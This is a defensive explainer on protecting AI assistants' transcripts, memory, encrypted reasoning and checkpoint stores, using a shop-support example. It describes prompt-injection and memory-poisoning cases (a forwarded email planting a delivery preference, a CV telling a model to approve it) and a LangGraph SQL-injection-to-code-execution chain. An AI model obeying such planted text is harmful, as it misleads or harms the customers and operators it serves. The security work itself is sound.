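# Protecting the memory, session state and database queries of AI assistants

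## What an AI assistant stores and how it goes wrong

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model keeps records, such as what the customer wrote a minute ago, what happened in last month's conversation, and how far a refund has got. These records are the assistant's stored state, and the assistant acts on them as if they were true. If one is wrong, the next reply will probably be wrong too, though it may look normal.

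Suppose an online shop sells household goods. Its support assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns, remembers customers from earlier conversations, and looks up purchases in a database table called `orders`. Each row has a `customer_id`, the number of the customer who placed the order. Maria is customer 4471 and Jonas is customer 5820.

### How the software rebuilds the context

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, which means the application sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". When Maria writes "and the other one?", the shop's software has to send everything the model needs to work out which one she means.

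Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's message threads, still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to stored conversations. Storing the history this way means developers write less code, but the earlier text still goes into the model as input with each request, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

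A model's context is all the text it receives for one response. The shop's software assembles it from several pieces, starting with the developers' instructions, such as to be polite and never to promise a refund above £50 without asking a colleague. Instructions usually have their own field, but on recent Claude models an application can also add a system message partway through a conversation. Anthropic gives that message the same authority as the opening instructions. A saved conversation can therefore contain entries with the developers' full authority, so it matters who can edit it.

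The transcript is the ordered record of messages and tool results in one conversation. Each message has a label, such as "user" or "assistant", but the software sets that label, so it doesn't prove who wrote the message. Anthropic points out that developers can supply synthetic earlier assistant turns that Claude didn't write. A forged turn in which the assistant promises Maria a full refund therefore reaches the model in the same form as a real one. The transcript is part of the session state, which is everything the system saves so that a conversation or task can resume. For the shop, this also includes the customer number from Maria's login and the step that a half-finished return has reached. A checkpoint is a saved snapshot from which a run can resume.

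When a conversation outgrows the context window, compaction replaces the older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes the summary, either when the application asks for one or when the input reaches a set length. The application can keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarising prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs.

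*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an assistant that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350-turn history has been summarised at least three times. A rare but critical instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive the first round of summarising but be lost by the third. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but Du says it mirrors problems reported in deployed chatbots and coding assistants. Du proposes keeping the raw records in a separate store alongside the summary.

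Long-term memory is what the assistant keeps across sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on such memory, describe a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request in that session, and $\tau_t$ the record of everything that happened in it. Then

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

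The retrieval step $\rho$ searches the memory as the previous session left it and returns the entries $c_t$ that seem relevant. The software places them before the request in a fresh context. When the session ends, the update step $U$ uses the session's record $\tau_t$ to change the memory, for example by extracting facts or by merging or rewriting entries. That record includes whatever the assistant did because of $c_t$, so an entry from March can shape what the assistant writes into memory in June. Du therefore warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

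The entries themselves differ in kind. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide long-term memory into three types:

- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings. The shop's assistant might store that Maria lives at 12 Mill Lane, or that the courier does not deliver on Sundays.
- Experience memory holds past actions and how they turned out, for example that a claim for a lost parcel succeeded once the assistant had attached the tracking page.
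- Procedural memory holds sequences of steps to reuse. For a return, the assistant checks the delivery date, confirms that the item is unused, creates a label and starts the refund.

Other authors classify memory differently. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count reusable skills as part of experiential memory in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, which Dash and colleagues draw on, while Du prefers the psychologists' terms "episodic" and "semantic". Du also shows how an entry can pass from one kind to another. For example, after hundreds of return requests, a support assistant might derive a general rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. For security, procedural memory is worth keeping as a separate category. Dash and colleagues rate it as the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the assistant does. A false fact about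 Maria disrupts her deliveries, but a false step in the returns procedure affects every customer who returns something if the shop shares its procedures across customers.

The last items are results from tools and databases, such as a tracking page, an email from the courier, or rows from `orders`. The software adds them to the transcript while the assistant works. By Maria's next message, they are part of the stored state, including any text that a stranger wrote.

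### Tampering, poisoning and stale state

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists many definitions of the security term *integrity*, and most require that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since its creation. An assistant's memory can meet that requirement and still mislead, because the content may have been false when the system first stored it or may have become outdated since. For an assistant, then, integrity has to mean that an entry is unchanged since the system wrote it, came from a source entitled to supply it, and is still accurate.

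Tampering, which means changing stored state outside the system's normal ways of writing it, breaks the first condition. Suppose a person with a stolen database password opens Maria's saved conversation and edits an assistant turn so that it promises her £400. On the next call, the model receives the promise in the history and may well honour it. A message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the data with a secret key, detects such edits because it no longer matches once anyone without the key has changed the data.

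In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save planted content to its own memory. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can only place content where the assistant will come across it, in a web page, a document or an email. The attacker cannot read or modify the memory directly, change the instructions or pose as the user. The attack works if the assistant writes the planted content to memory through one of its normal routes and a later session retrieves it. For example, suppose Maria forwards an email that appears to come from the courier, and one sentence in it claims that she wants all her parcels sent to a pick-up point across town. The assistant stores this as her preference. A MAC does not detect this, because the system itself wrote the entry and the tag is valid.

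Memory can prolong the harm from an attack. Prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, normally requires that text to be in the context every time, whereas memory poisoning requires only one successful write. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents a user's wishes and asks for copies of outgoing invoices. An assistant without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the request as a preference and apply it to every invoice from then on. Dash and colleagues found that memory poisoning attacks succeeded about half the time on average across the two agent systems they tested.

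Tampering and poisoning can be hard to tell apart. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. A developer copied a software project and approved the assistant's suggestion to install the missing packages. Malicious content then reached the assistant's persistent memory and global configuration, and through them the system prompt, where it could influence later sessions in other projects, even after a reboot. OWASP classes this as memory poisoning, but an installed package is code, and code can write to a memory file without going through the assistant. An auditor who checks only what the assistant itself saves to memory would miss that path. Anthropic has since removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed the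 route Cisco reported.

Stale state is content that was once true or authorised and no longer is, and it can arise without an attacker. Maria moves house in September, but the assistant still has her Mill Lane address, which had been correct since March, and sends her next parcel to the new tenants. Permissions can go stale too. Maria once let her brother ask about her orders but has since changed her mind. Du notes that stale recall can be worse than no recall, and the address is a fair example, since an assistant with no entry would have asked her.

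Storing the new address may not solve the problem. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 expert-checked conflicts between old and new information, found that models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always apply the updated fact. The models were also highly susceptible to questions that assumed the old fact was still true. In the shop example, such a question might be "Will it reach Mill Lane by Friday?"

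### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a very similar problem with untrusted text, and there the cure is close to complete. SQL is the standard language for querying tables of data. Here are three rows of the shop's `orders` table:

| order_id | customer_id | item | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 4471 | kettle | delivered |
| 1043 | 5820 | desk lamp | in transit |
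| 1057 | 4471 | toaster | in transit |

The query `SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 4471` returns Maria's orders, a kettle and a toaster. Suppose the shop's website lets her type in an order number and pastes whatever she types into the text of the query. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the query's condition, and the database may then return everybody's orders. This is SQL injection, where input changes the structure of a query instead of serving only as a value.

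The cure is to send the value separately, as a bound parameter:

```sql
SELECT item, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND order_id = $2;
```

The developers set this text in advance. The program then fills `$1` with 4471, from Maria's login, and `$2` with whatever she typed. For PostgreSQL, a widely used database, *Command Execution Functions* describes a function that takes the command and the values as separate arguments. The function accepts only one command at a time. If Maria types a fragment of SQL, the database treats the whole fragment as an order number and either finds no match or rejects it. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, queries in this style let the database distinguish code from data whatever the user enters.

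Binding has limits even for database queries. A program cannot bind the name of a table or column, and binding does not check that the person asking is really 4471. It protects a query whose text the developers wrote, but an assistant that generates its own SQL writes the command part too.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, even though data ends up working as an instruction in both. Its example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it. A database can keep instructions and data apart because its engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. A model has no such division. It receives a sequence of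 tokens, which are word fragments, and predicts the next one, so it processes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence as earlier tokens.

Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by putting tags around untrusted text, and model makers can train models to prioritize real instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but he argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He bases this conclusion on how models work rather than on experiments, and a different kind of model could overturn it, but it is still the safer assumption for anyone building on today's models.

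The shop can store the courier's sentence in a column named `untrusted_text`, with its date and source. Once the software copies that sentence into the context, it is no longer in a separate column, and any label copied with it is just more text. The context has no equivalent of `$1`, the placeholder that keeps a value separate from the commands in a database query. Protection therefore has to act before an entry reaches the context, or limit what the assistant can do afterwards. David C favours fixed safeguards outside the model. He passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A courier cannot issue refunds, so under this rule the assistant cannot issue them either while it is processing the courier's email.

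### The state the shop has to protect

| Piece of state | Who normally writes it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop's developers | Every reply, and the limits on refunds and tools |
| Transcript | The customer, the model and the tools in turn; the shop's software saves it | What the assistant treats as already said, promised or done |
| Other session state, including checkpoints | The shop's software | Which customer the assistant is serving, and where an interrupted return resumes |
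| Summary | The model, during compaction | Every later turn, once the older ones have left the context |
| Factual memory | The model or the memory software, from conversations and documents | Addresses, preferences and permissions in later sessions |
| Experience memory | The model or the memory software, from finished tasks | Which approach the assistant tries next time |
| Procedural memory | The developers, or the model from finished tasks | The steps of every task that matches the procedure |
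| Results from outside tools | Couriers, email senders, websites | The current answer, and any summary or memory that draws on it |
| Rows in `orders` | The shop's ordering system | Answers about purchases, and whether a return or refund goes ahead |

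## Detecting changes to the transcript

The shop first has to decide whether Maria's browser or its own server keeps the transcript between messages. If the browser keeps it, the browser sends the whole conversation each time Maria writes; otherwise, it sends only the new message and a session cookie. Keeping the transcript in the browser means that the shop stores nothing and any of its servers can answer any message. But Maria could use her browser's developer tools to add a turn in which the assistant promises her £400, and the shop could not distinguish it from a real turn without checking the history.

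The shop faces the same choice with its model provider, where the shop's server is the client. OpenAI's *Conversation state* and Anthropic's guide both show developers how to write earlier assistant turns themselves, so the shop can't rely on the provider to notice a forged one. If OpenAI stores the conversation, the shop sends a lasting identifier instead of the history. The shop then has to check that the identifier belongs to the logged-in customer, because it uses its own credentials for every customer's requests.

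For most shops, it is better to keep the transcript on their own server, where customers can't edit it. Someone with write access to the database still can, and a bug can save one customer's turn in another's conversation. A message authentication code (MAC) detects both, provided that the key is not in the same database. If the browser stores the transcript, a MAC is essential.

### Building the check

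A tag that covers only a message's text would reveal an edit, but an attacker could still move the message and its tag somewhere else. Each tag therefore has to cover the message's place in the conversation too:

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(s,\ i,\ t_{i-1},\ r_i,\ m_i)$$

Here $k$ is the secret key, $s$ the session identifier, $i$ the message's position, $t_{i-1}$ the previous message's tag, $r_i$ the role ("user" or "assistant") and $m_i$ the content. The first message has no previous tag, so $t_0$ is a fixed value, such as 32 zero bytes. Each tag depends on the one before it, so the tags form a chain.

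Suppose Maria's session has the identifier M-301. The tags below are invented and shortened to four characters. A real tag from the widely used HMAC-SHA256 method has 64 characters.

| Position | Role | Content | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | My kettle leaks. Can I have a refund? | a41f |
| 2 | assistant | I have refunded £28 to your card. | 7c3a |
| 3 | user | Thanks. Where is my toaster? | e092 |

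When the first message arrives, the server computes a41f from M-301, position 1, the zero bytes, the role and the text. It computes 7c3a for the assistant's reply in the same way, with a41f as the previous tag. The server recomputes every tag from position 1 before each later call to the model and compares it with the one in the transcript.

If an attacker changes the second turn to "I will refund £400 to your card," the server recomputes the tag and gets, say, 51e0, which does not match the 7c3a in the transcript. Without the key, the attacker cannot work out that the new text needs 51e0.

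If the second and third turns are swapped, the server computes a tag for "Thanks. Where is my toaster?" at position 2, after a41f. The stored tag, e092, was computed for position 3, after 7c3a, so the check fails. The previous tag alone would be enough to catch this, but including the position adds almost no overhead and helps whoever reads the error log.

Suppose someone copies a genuine reply promising Jonas £45 for his desk lamp from his conversation into Maria's. The server recomputes the tag with Maria's session identifier, M-301, instead of Jonas's and gets a different result. The session identifier matters most when someone copies a whole conversation from its first turn, because the positions and previous tags still fit together. The server must take the identifier from Maria's login, because Jonas's conversation will pass the check if the server reads his identifier from the submitted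 transcript.

If someone removes the last two turns, the second and third, the first turn's tag (a41f) is still correct because it doesn't depend on anything that came later. The model then receives a refund request that appears unanswered, and it may refund the £28 again.

The server must also set the role of every new message itself. If the browser can submit a message labelled "assistant" and the server signs it, Maria has a forged promise with a valid tag.

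### What the server has to remember

Tags inside the transcript, however they are arranged, cannot reveal that the ending has been removed, because the shortened transcript is identical to the real one at an earlier point. For the same reason, they cannot reveal that someone has sent back an old copy. If Maria saves the transcript after her first message and sends it back next week, every tag in it is genuine.

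The server therefore needs to keep a small record outside the transcript. For session M-301, this record contains the turn count, 3, and the latest tag, e092. The server accepts a transcript only if all the tags match and the last one is e092. The shortened copy ends in a41f, so the server rejects it and can tell from the count that two turns are missing.

A count without the latest tag would be weaker. Suppose Maria has the conversation open in two browser tabs and sends a different fourth message from each at the same moment. The server might sign both, leaving two valid transcripts that it could not tell apart by length. To prevent this, the server should replace e092 with the new tag only if the record still contains e092 at that moment. The slower tab then gets an error and reloads the conversation.

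The record should be kept in a separate store with its own password. If it sits beside the transcripts, anyone who restores Monday's backup of the database takes both back to Monday, and they will still match. A shop could keep the whole transcript instead, but the record takes up only a few dozen bytes and contains nothing the customer wrote, which may suit a shop that doesn't want to retain conversations.

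Even with these protections, the refund tool should look up order 1042 in the shop's payment records before it pays, because the transcript is an unreliable record of whether a payment has already been made.

### Encoding the fields

The server has to turn the five fields into one string of bytes before it can compute a tag, and joining them end to end is a mistake. Session M-30 at position 11 and session M-301 at position 1 both become `M-3011`. Whether an attacker could exploit that depends on the other fields, but it is easier to remove the ambiguity than to prove it harmless. The usual remedy is to put each field's length in front of it, as in this Python function, which takes its text fields as bytes:

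```python
import hashlib, hmac

def field(value):
    return len(value).to_bytes(8, "big") + value

def make_tag(key, session, position, previous, role, content):
    parts = [b"shop-transcript-v1", session,
             str(position).encode(), previous, role, content]
    data = b"".join(field(p) for p in parts)
    return hmac.new(key, data, hashlib.sha256).digest()
```

Because of the label at the start, a tag that the shop made with the same key for another purpose can't pass as a transcript tag. The shop can compare tags with Python's `hmac.compare_digest`, which is designed not to reveal through its timing how much of a guessed tag was right.

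The check can also raise a false alarm. Software often stores messages as JSON, a text format in which the same message can have its fields in a different order or extra spaces. If one program saves the message and another rewrites it differently, the tag no longer matches, although the meaning hasn't changed. The simplest solution is to compute the tag over the exact bytes the server stores, and to check those bytes before any program parses them.

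The content field must include everything the model will read: the visible text, the name and arguments of each tool call, the tool's result, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of any attached picture. If the tag doesn't cover tool results, an attacker can change the result of a courier lookup from "delivered" to "lost" without breaking the chain.

Legitimate software also rewrites transcripts. When compaction replaces forty old turns with a summary, the recent turns no longer follow the tags from which their own tags were computed. The server can start a new chain whose first entry contains the summary and the old chain's final tag. It should also keep the old chain so that an auditor can compare the summary with the turns it replaced.

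### Keeping and changing the key

Anyone who has the key can forge tags, so the key belongs in a key management service, which computes tags on request without handing out the key. The browser must never receive the key, and neither should the model, which might repeat it, or any tool that can run code for the model. A MAC uses the same key to make and check tags, so an outside auditor given the key to check transcripts can also forge tags. If outsiders have to check transcripts, the shop can use digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a public key that can't be used to sign.

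The shop should also replace the key from time to time. To allow this, it stores a key number beside each tag. The server tags new messages with the new key and keeps the old one only to check earlier tags, until the last conversation that depends on it has expired.

The chain helps if an old key leaks. Suppose Maria's fourth message is the first under key 2. Its tag covers e092, and so depends on everything before it. A thief who has key 1 can alter the second turn and compute a matching tag, but that changes the third tag, so the fourth no longer matches. Conversations that ended under key 1 lack this protection, so the shop has to check them against the latest tags in its separate record or a backup from before the leak. It should not sign old transcripts again with the new key without checking them first, because that would give any altered ones valid tags.

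### Signed reasoning in Claude

Anthropic runs a check of this kind on part of the transcript. Before answering, Claude may work through the problem in a "thinking block", of which the developer sees at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the block's `signature` field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, and that the developer's software sends this field back with later requests. The API, the interface through which software calls the model, also uses the field to verify that Claude produced the block.

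Anthropic already verified the origin of thinking blocks in 2025. When it launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it added a check on what comes before each block, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* states that each block is tied to the instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these changes, all the thinking blocks after the change fail the check. Which customers this affects depends on the model and the age of the account, according to Anthropic's help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*.

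| Model | Accounts where the check applies | Does a block work only in the account that made it, or a linked one? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 also has preserved thinking, although the help-centre article doesn't mention it. The rules also apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

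The stated purpose is to protect against distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic says that a user who altered earlier turns could make Claude reveal the reasoning that the encryption was meant to hide. The company started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there.

Honest software edits history as well, and some of it stopped working. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the usual causes, and Anthropic offers a substitute for most of them:

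| Edit that breaks the check | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Inserting a reminder in one turn and deleting it afterwards | A system message that applies to one turn and then stays in the history without effect |
| Rewriting the developers' instructions | A new system message at the current point in the conversation |
| Changing the list of tools | A tool change that the software adds mid-conversation (in beta) |
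| Summarising old turns in the developer's own code while keeping recent turns and their thinking | Anthropic's own compaction |

All of these leave the software adding to the history without altering it, which is also the discipline that the shop's own chain requires.

A request that fails the check normally returns a 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request, with a message that the block "is bound to a different conversation". The message may also name what changed, but Anthropic warns developers not to write code that depends on its wording. Resending the same request doesn't help, and neither does correcting the software if the saved history still contains the edit. The developer can delete the failing block and all later thinking blocks, or turn on a setting called `drop_block`, which makes the API leave out the affected reasoning and list what it left out. The API always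 drops blocks from another account, or from a model whose reasoning the current model can't read, so they never cause an error.

Dropping reasoning can make an assistant perform worse. A bug in Claude Code kept discarding thinking blocks, and Anthropic later reported that the assistant had carried on working "increasingly without memory" of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic adds that dropping blocks can make responses considerably longer, and therefore more expensive, and recommends doing so only as a stopgap.

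Intact transcripts can also cause errors. On 23 January 2026, before the new rules, histories with valid signatures produced errors when customers moved them between cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the platforms until the company had a fix. The shop should plan for such errors. When its own check fails, the server should log the failing position, stop using that copy, and then load a trusted copy or open a new conversation.

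Relying on Anthropic's check instead of the shop's own chain would leave large gaps. Someone who edits Maria's transcript can delete the thinking blocks after the edit, which is what Anthropic tells developers to do when a conversation is stuck. Claude also skips thinking on simple requests, so some edits have no later thinking block that would fail the check. And if someone removes the end of the conversation, each remaining block still has the same text before it and passes. These gaps matter little for stopping distillation, because the user wants to keep the reasoning, but someone forging a refund can delete it without losing anything they need.

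The check can still provide a simple warning of possible edits. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, suggests turning on `drop_block` and logging the dropped blocks to audit transcript edits. If the shop's software never rewrites a conversation, a dropped block in it would be worth investigating.

Encrypted reasoning also makes it harder to clean up a transcript. Suppose the shop deletes text that a stranger injected into Maria's conversation. Claude may have repeated or acted on that text in its reasoning, and the shop cannot see whether it did. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove injected text, secrets or personal data to remove every thinking block after the material first appears.

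### Encrypted reasoning from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI returns its models' reasoning as encrypted items by default, and developers who manage the history themselves are supposed to send every item back. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents the encryption as a way to help developers who can't let OpenAI store the conversation. It also says that users see only a summary of the reasoning, "for safety".

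These reasoning items are tied to the organisation that created them. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) encountered this restriction at LiteLLM, whose software spreads requests over several accounts. When a follow-up request reached a different organisation's account, OpenAI rejected it with the error `invalid_encrypted_content`. The forum thread *Codex App* describes a user of OpenAI's coding app who got the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key mid-session. Another user replied that the conversation could continue only if somebody removed the reasoning items from the saved files. Anthropic instead drops reasoning from another account and answers without it, so its customers may not notice the loss.

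Google's Gemini API has an equivalent called thought signatures. When Gemini 3 was released in late 2025, the API rejected requests that returned a tool's result without the tool call's signature. This requirement keeps the model's reasoning connected to its actions. Neither thought signatures nor OpenAI's encrypted items can replace a tag on Maria's messages or on the courier's tracking page.

### Unchanged does not mean true

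A valid tag shows only that the text hasn't changed since the server signed it, so the chain protects the false claim in Maria's forwarded email just as it protects her own words.

This weakness is more serious for encrypted reasoning. Willison (2026) reports on research in which harmful instructions ended up inside a model's genuine reasoning. Models that later received that reasoning were much more likely to follow those instructions than instructions from elsewhere. Three weeks after his post, Anthropic introduced a check that should stop people from moving such a reasoning block into a different conversation on the models it covers. The check cannot help when the model read the harmful text in the same conversation, because nothing before the block has changed.

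## Securing the database that holds the state

Agent frameworks save session state in a checkpoint store, usually a database with one checkpoint for each step. Suppose Maria asks to return her toaster, and the assistant has to wait for a colleague to approve the refund. When the approval arrives the next day, the software loads the latest checkpoint, which includes the refund amount and the next tool call, and continues from there.

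In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a checkpoint contains the state of every component in the workflow, the messages waiting for the next step, pending requests and responses, and any shared state. Anyone who can write to the store can therefore mark Maria's refund as approved or change the amount without manipulating the model. Microsoft calls the storage a "trust boundary" and tells developers never to load checkpoints that someone may have tampered with.

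An attacker who can run code on the agent's server gains even more. Check Point, a security company, says the attacker can get the keys for the model provider, every past conversation, the connected customer records and a route into the internal network. The attacker can also change how the agent behaves from then on.

### How a search for old checkpoints led to code execution

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how Check Point's researchers found a way to turn SQL injection into remote code execution in LangGraph, an open-source agent framework with over 50 million downloads a month. Remote code execution means running one's own commands on someone else's server.

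LangGraph's function `get_state_history()` returns earlier checkpoints. It accepts a filter made of keys and values, for example to find the checkpoints whose `source` is `input`. For each pair, the version of the store that uses SQLite, a small database kept in a single file, added a condition to its query. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```sql
json_extract(metadata, '$.KEY') = ?
```

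LangGraph bound the value to the question mark placeholder in the query but inserted the key directly into the SQL text. If an application let users choose the key, a user could write one that closed the quoted string early, causing the database to process the rest of the key as SQL.

SQL's `UNION` command adds the rows of a second query to the results of the first. The second query can list values directly instead of reading them from a table, so an attacker could add an invented checkpoint to the search results without writing anything to the database. LangGraph decoded this row like any other.

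The decoder was the other weak point. LangGraph stores checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format that developers can extend with custom types. LangGraph had added a type for rebuilding Python objects. It stored the name of a module, the name of a function in that module and an argument. The decoder imported the module and called the function with the argument. This was convenient for restoring a date, but the decoder accepted any function, including one that runs operating-system commands.

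Porat also reports an injection flaw in the store for Redis, another database. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026), that store pasted in both keys and values. Check Point reported all three flaws to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, on 19 November 2025, and published its findings on 11 June 2026. Each flaw has a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw:

| CVE number | Flaw | Version with the fix | Date of the fix |
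|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection in the SQLite store | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Query injection in the Redis store | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 (JavaScript) | 20 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe decoding of msgpack checkpoints | `langgraph` 1.0.10 | 5 March 2026 |

For the decoding flaw, Porat's timeline instead gives `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, so an auditor should check both packages.

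The injection flaws expose an application only if it runs on the developers' own server, uses the SQLite or Redis store, and passes a user-supplied filter to `get_state_history()`. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and isn't vulnerable. Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so unless the developers add a login, anyone who can reach the server can try to exploit the flaws.

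LangChain's advisory on the SQLite flaw, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), acknowledges that the injection bypasses access controls based on metadata. It also suggests that users who can choose any filter key probably have legitimate access to the checkpoint database already. That may be true of an internal tool for engineers, but a shop that lets Maria search her own history hasn't given her permission to read Jonas's.

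LangChain also plays down the decoding flaw. In its advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), it says the problem arises only after an attacker has gained write access to the store, and that it knows of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. That is fair for a server with the December fix, but without that fix an attacker needs no write access, because the injected query supplies the forged row. The severity scores don't reflect this either, because each covers one flaw on its own. OSV gives the SQLite injection 7.3 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives the decoding flaw 6.8.

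Even after updating, developers have to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true` to make the decoder block unlisted types. By default, the fixed version still rebuilds any type and only logs a warning for unregistered ones. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*, no patch is public, which contradicts LangChain's advisory.

### Keeping users' text out of the query

Binding every value prevents values from changing the query, and it has few drawbacks beyond the work of rewriting old code. Numbers need binding too. Porat found that LangGraph's SQLite and PostgreSQL stores inserted whole numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into the query text. The code declared them as integers, but Python doesn't enforce such declarations when a program runs, so text could get through.

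Some developers escape special characters by hand instead, which works only if they remember to do it everywhere. In Spring AI, a Java framework for applications that use language models, a function that searched chat messages in Redis omitted the escaping, although three other functions in the same class included it. According to Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026), an attacker could use this flaw to retrieve every conversation in the index. Escaping is a reasonable fallback where a query language has no bound parameters, but the escaping code should be in one place.

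Table and column names can't be bound, so the program has to choose them from a fixed list. SQLite does allow a program to bind the path to a JSON key, but then users could still search by any field, including ones the shop never meant to expose. A fixed list handles both problems:

```python
FILTERS = {
    "source": "json_extract(metadata, '$.source') = ?",
    "step":   "json_extract(metadata, '$.step') = ?",
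}
condition = FILTERS[requested]   # any other name raises an error
```

The user's text only selects an entry and never becomes part of the query, but a developer has to add a line for each new filter. LangGraph's separate store for long-term memory had the same flaw, with keys pasted into queries. OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-1529* confirms that fixed or allowlisted keys remove the risk.

Once auditors find one name pasted into a query, they should search the rest of the code for others. PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, fixed an injection through its table-name prefix, but only in its SQLite conversation store. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41496* (2026) reports nine other stores with the same fault and 52 places where unchecked text could enter a query.

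### Checking a checkpoint before decoding it

A decoder that produces only text, numbers, true or false values, lists and dictionaries cannot call a function named in the data. The shop can save a refund as the text "28.00" and convert it to an amount in its own code. This stops a forged checkpoint from running code, although the checkpoint could still contain a false approval. This approach requires extra conversion code and a migration for checkpoints in the old format.

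In version 1.22.0, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) switched its session storage from pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is decoded, to JSON. ADK's *Session database schema migration* provides a script for converting existing databases, but unconverted ones continue to work, so an up-to-date server may still be reading pickle.

Microsoft kept pickle for its file and Azure Cosmos DB stores but restricted the decoder to a list of safe types. Loading fails if a checkpoint contains any other type. LangGraph's strict mode works similarly, but some stores don't support the list, and LangGraph may then skip the check with only a warning. A developer's own decoding function can also bypass the check.

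A JSON decoder can also rebuild objects, so switching to JSON doesn't guarantee safety. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes code execution through LangGraph's JSON decoder, which LangChain fixed in `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0. Version 4.1.1 fixed another flaw in the decoder, CVE-2026-48775. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), that fix makes some checkpoints from before October 2025 load as plain dictionaries instead of the objects the application expects.

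The server should also verify a MAC on the stored bytes before decoding them, because hostile code would run during decoding. The MAC should cover the tenant, customer, session, step, metadata and checkpoint. It also has to cover the column that names the format, because LangGraph uses it to choose a decoder, and an attacker who changed it could switch to a less safe one.

The forged row in Porat's attack would have failed the MAC check because the attacker had no key. Restricting write access to the table would not have helped, because the attacker never wrote to it. However, a MAC doesn't stop an injected query from reading other people's data. An old but genuine checkpoint will also pass the check unless the server keeps a separate record of the latest tag.

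The main drawback of a MAC is that no program can change the state inside the database without invalidating the tag. The shop's server has to load the state, change it, compute a new tag and save everything again. A small open-source project that encrypts ADK sessions had a similar problem. According to adk-secure-sessions' *ADR-007* (2026), earlier versions of ADK updated part of the state with an SQL command, which left the project no point at which to encrypt it.

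### Checking who owns a session

The identifier M-301 tells the server which conversation to load, but knowing it doesn't prove that the caller is Maria. Identifiers turn up in logs, shared links and support emails. The server should therefore take the customer number from the login and include it in the query:

```sql
SELECT type, metadata, checkpoint, tag
FROM checkpoints
WHERE tenant_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2 AND session_id = $3
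ORDER BY step DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

If Jonas asks for M-301, the query returns nothing. The server should respond as it would for a session that doesn't exist, so that he can't find out which identifiers are in use. The drawback is that every function that loads state, including those in overnight jobs, needs the identity of whoever it is acting for. Staff with a reason to read Maria's conversation need a separate route that records each access.

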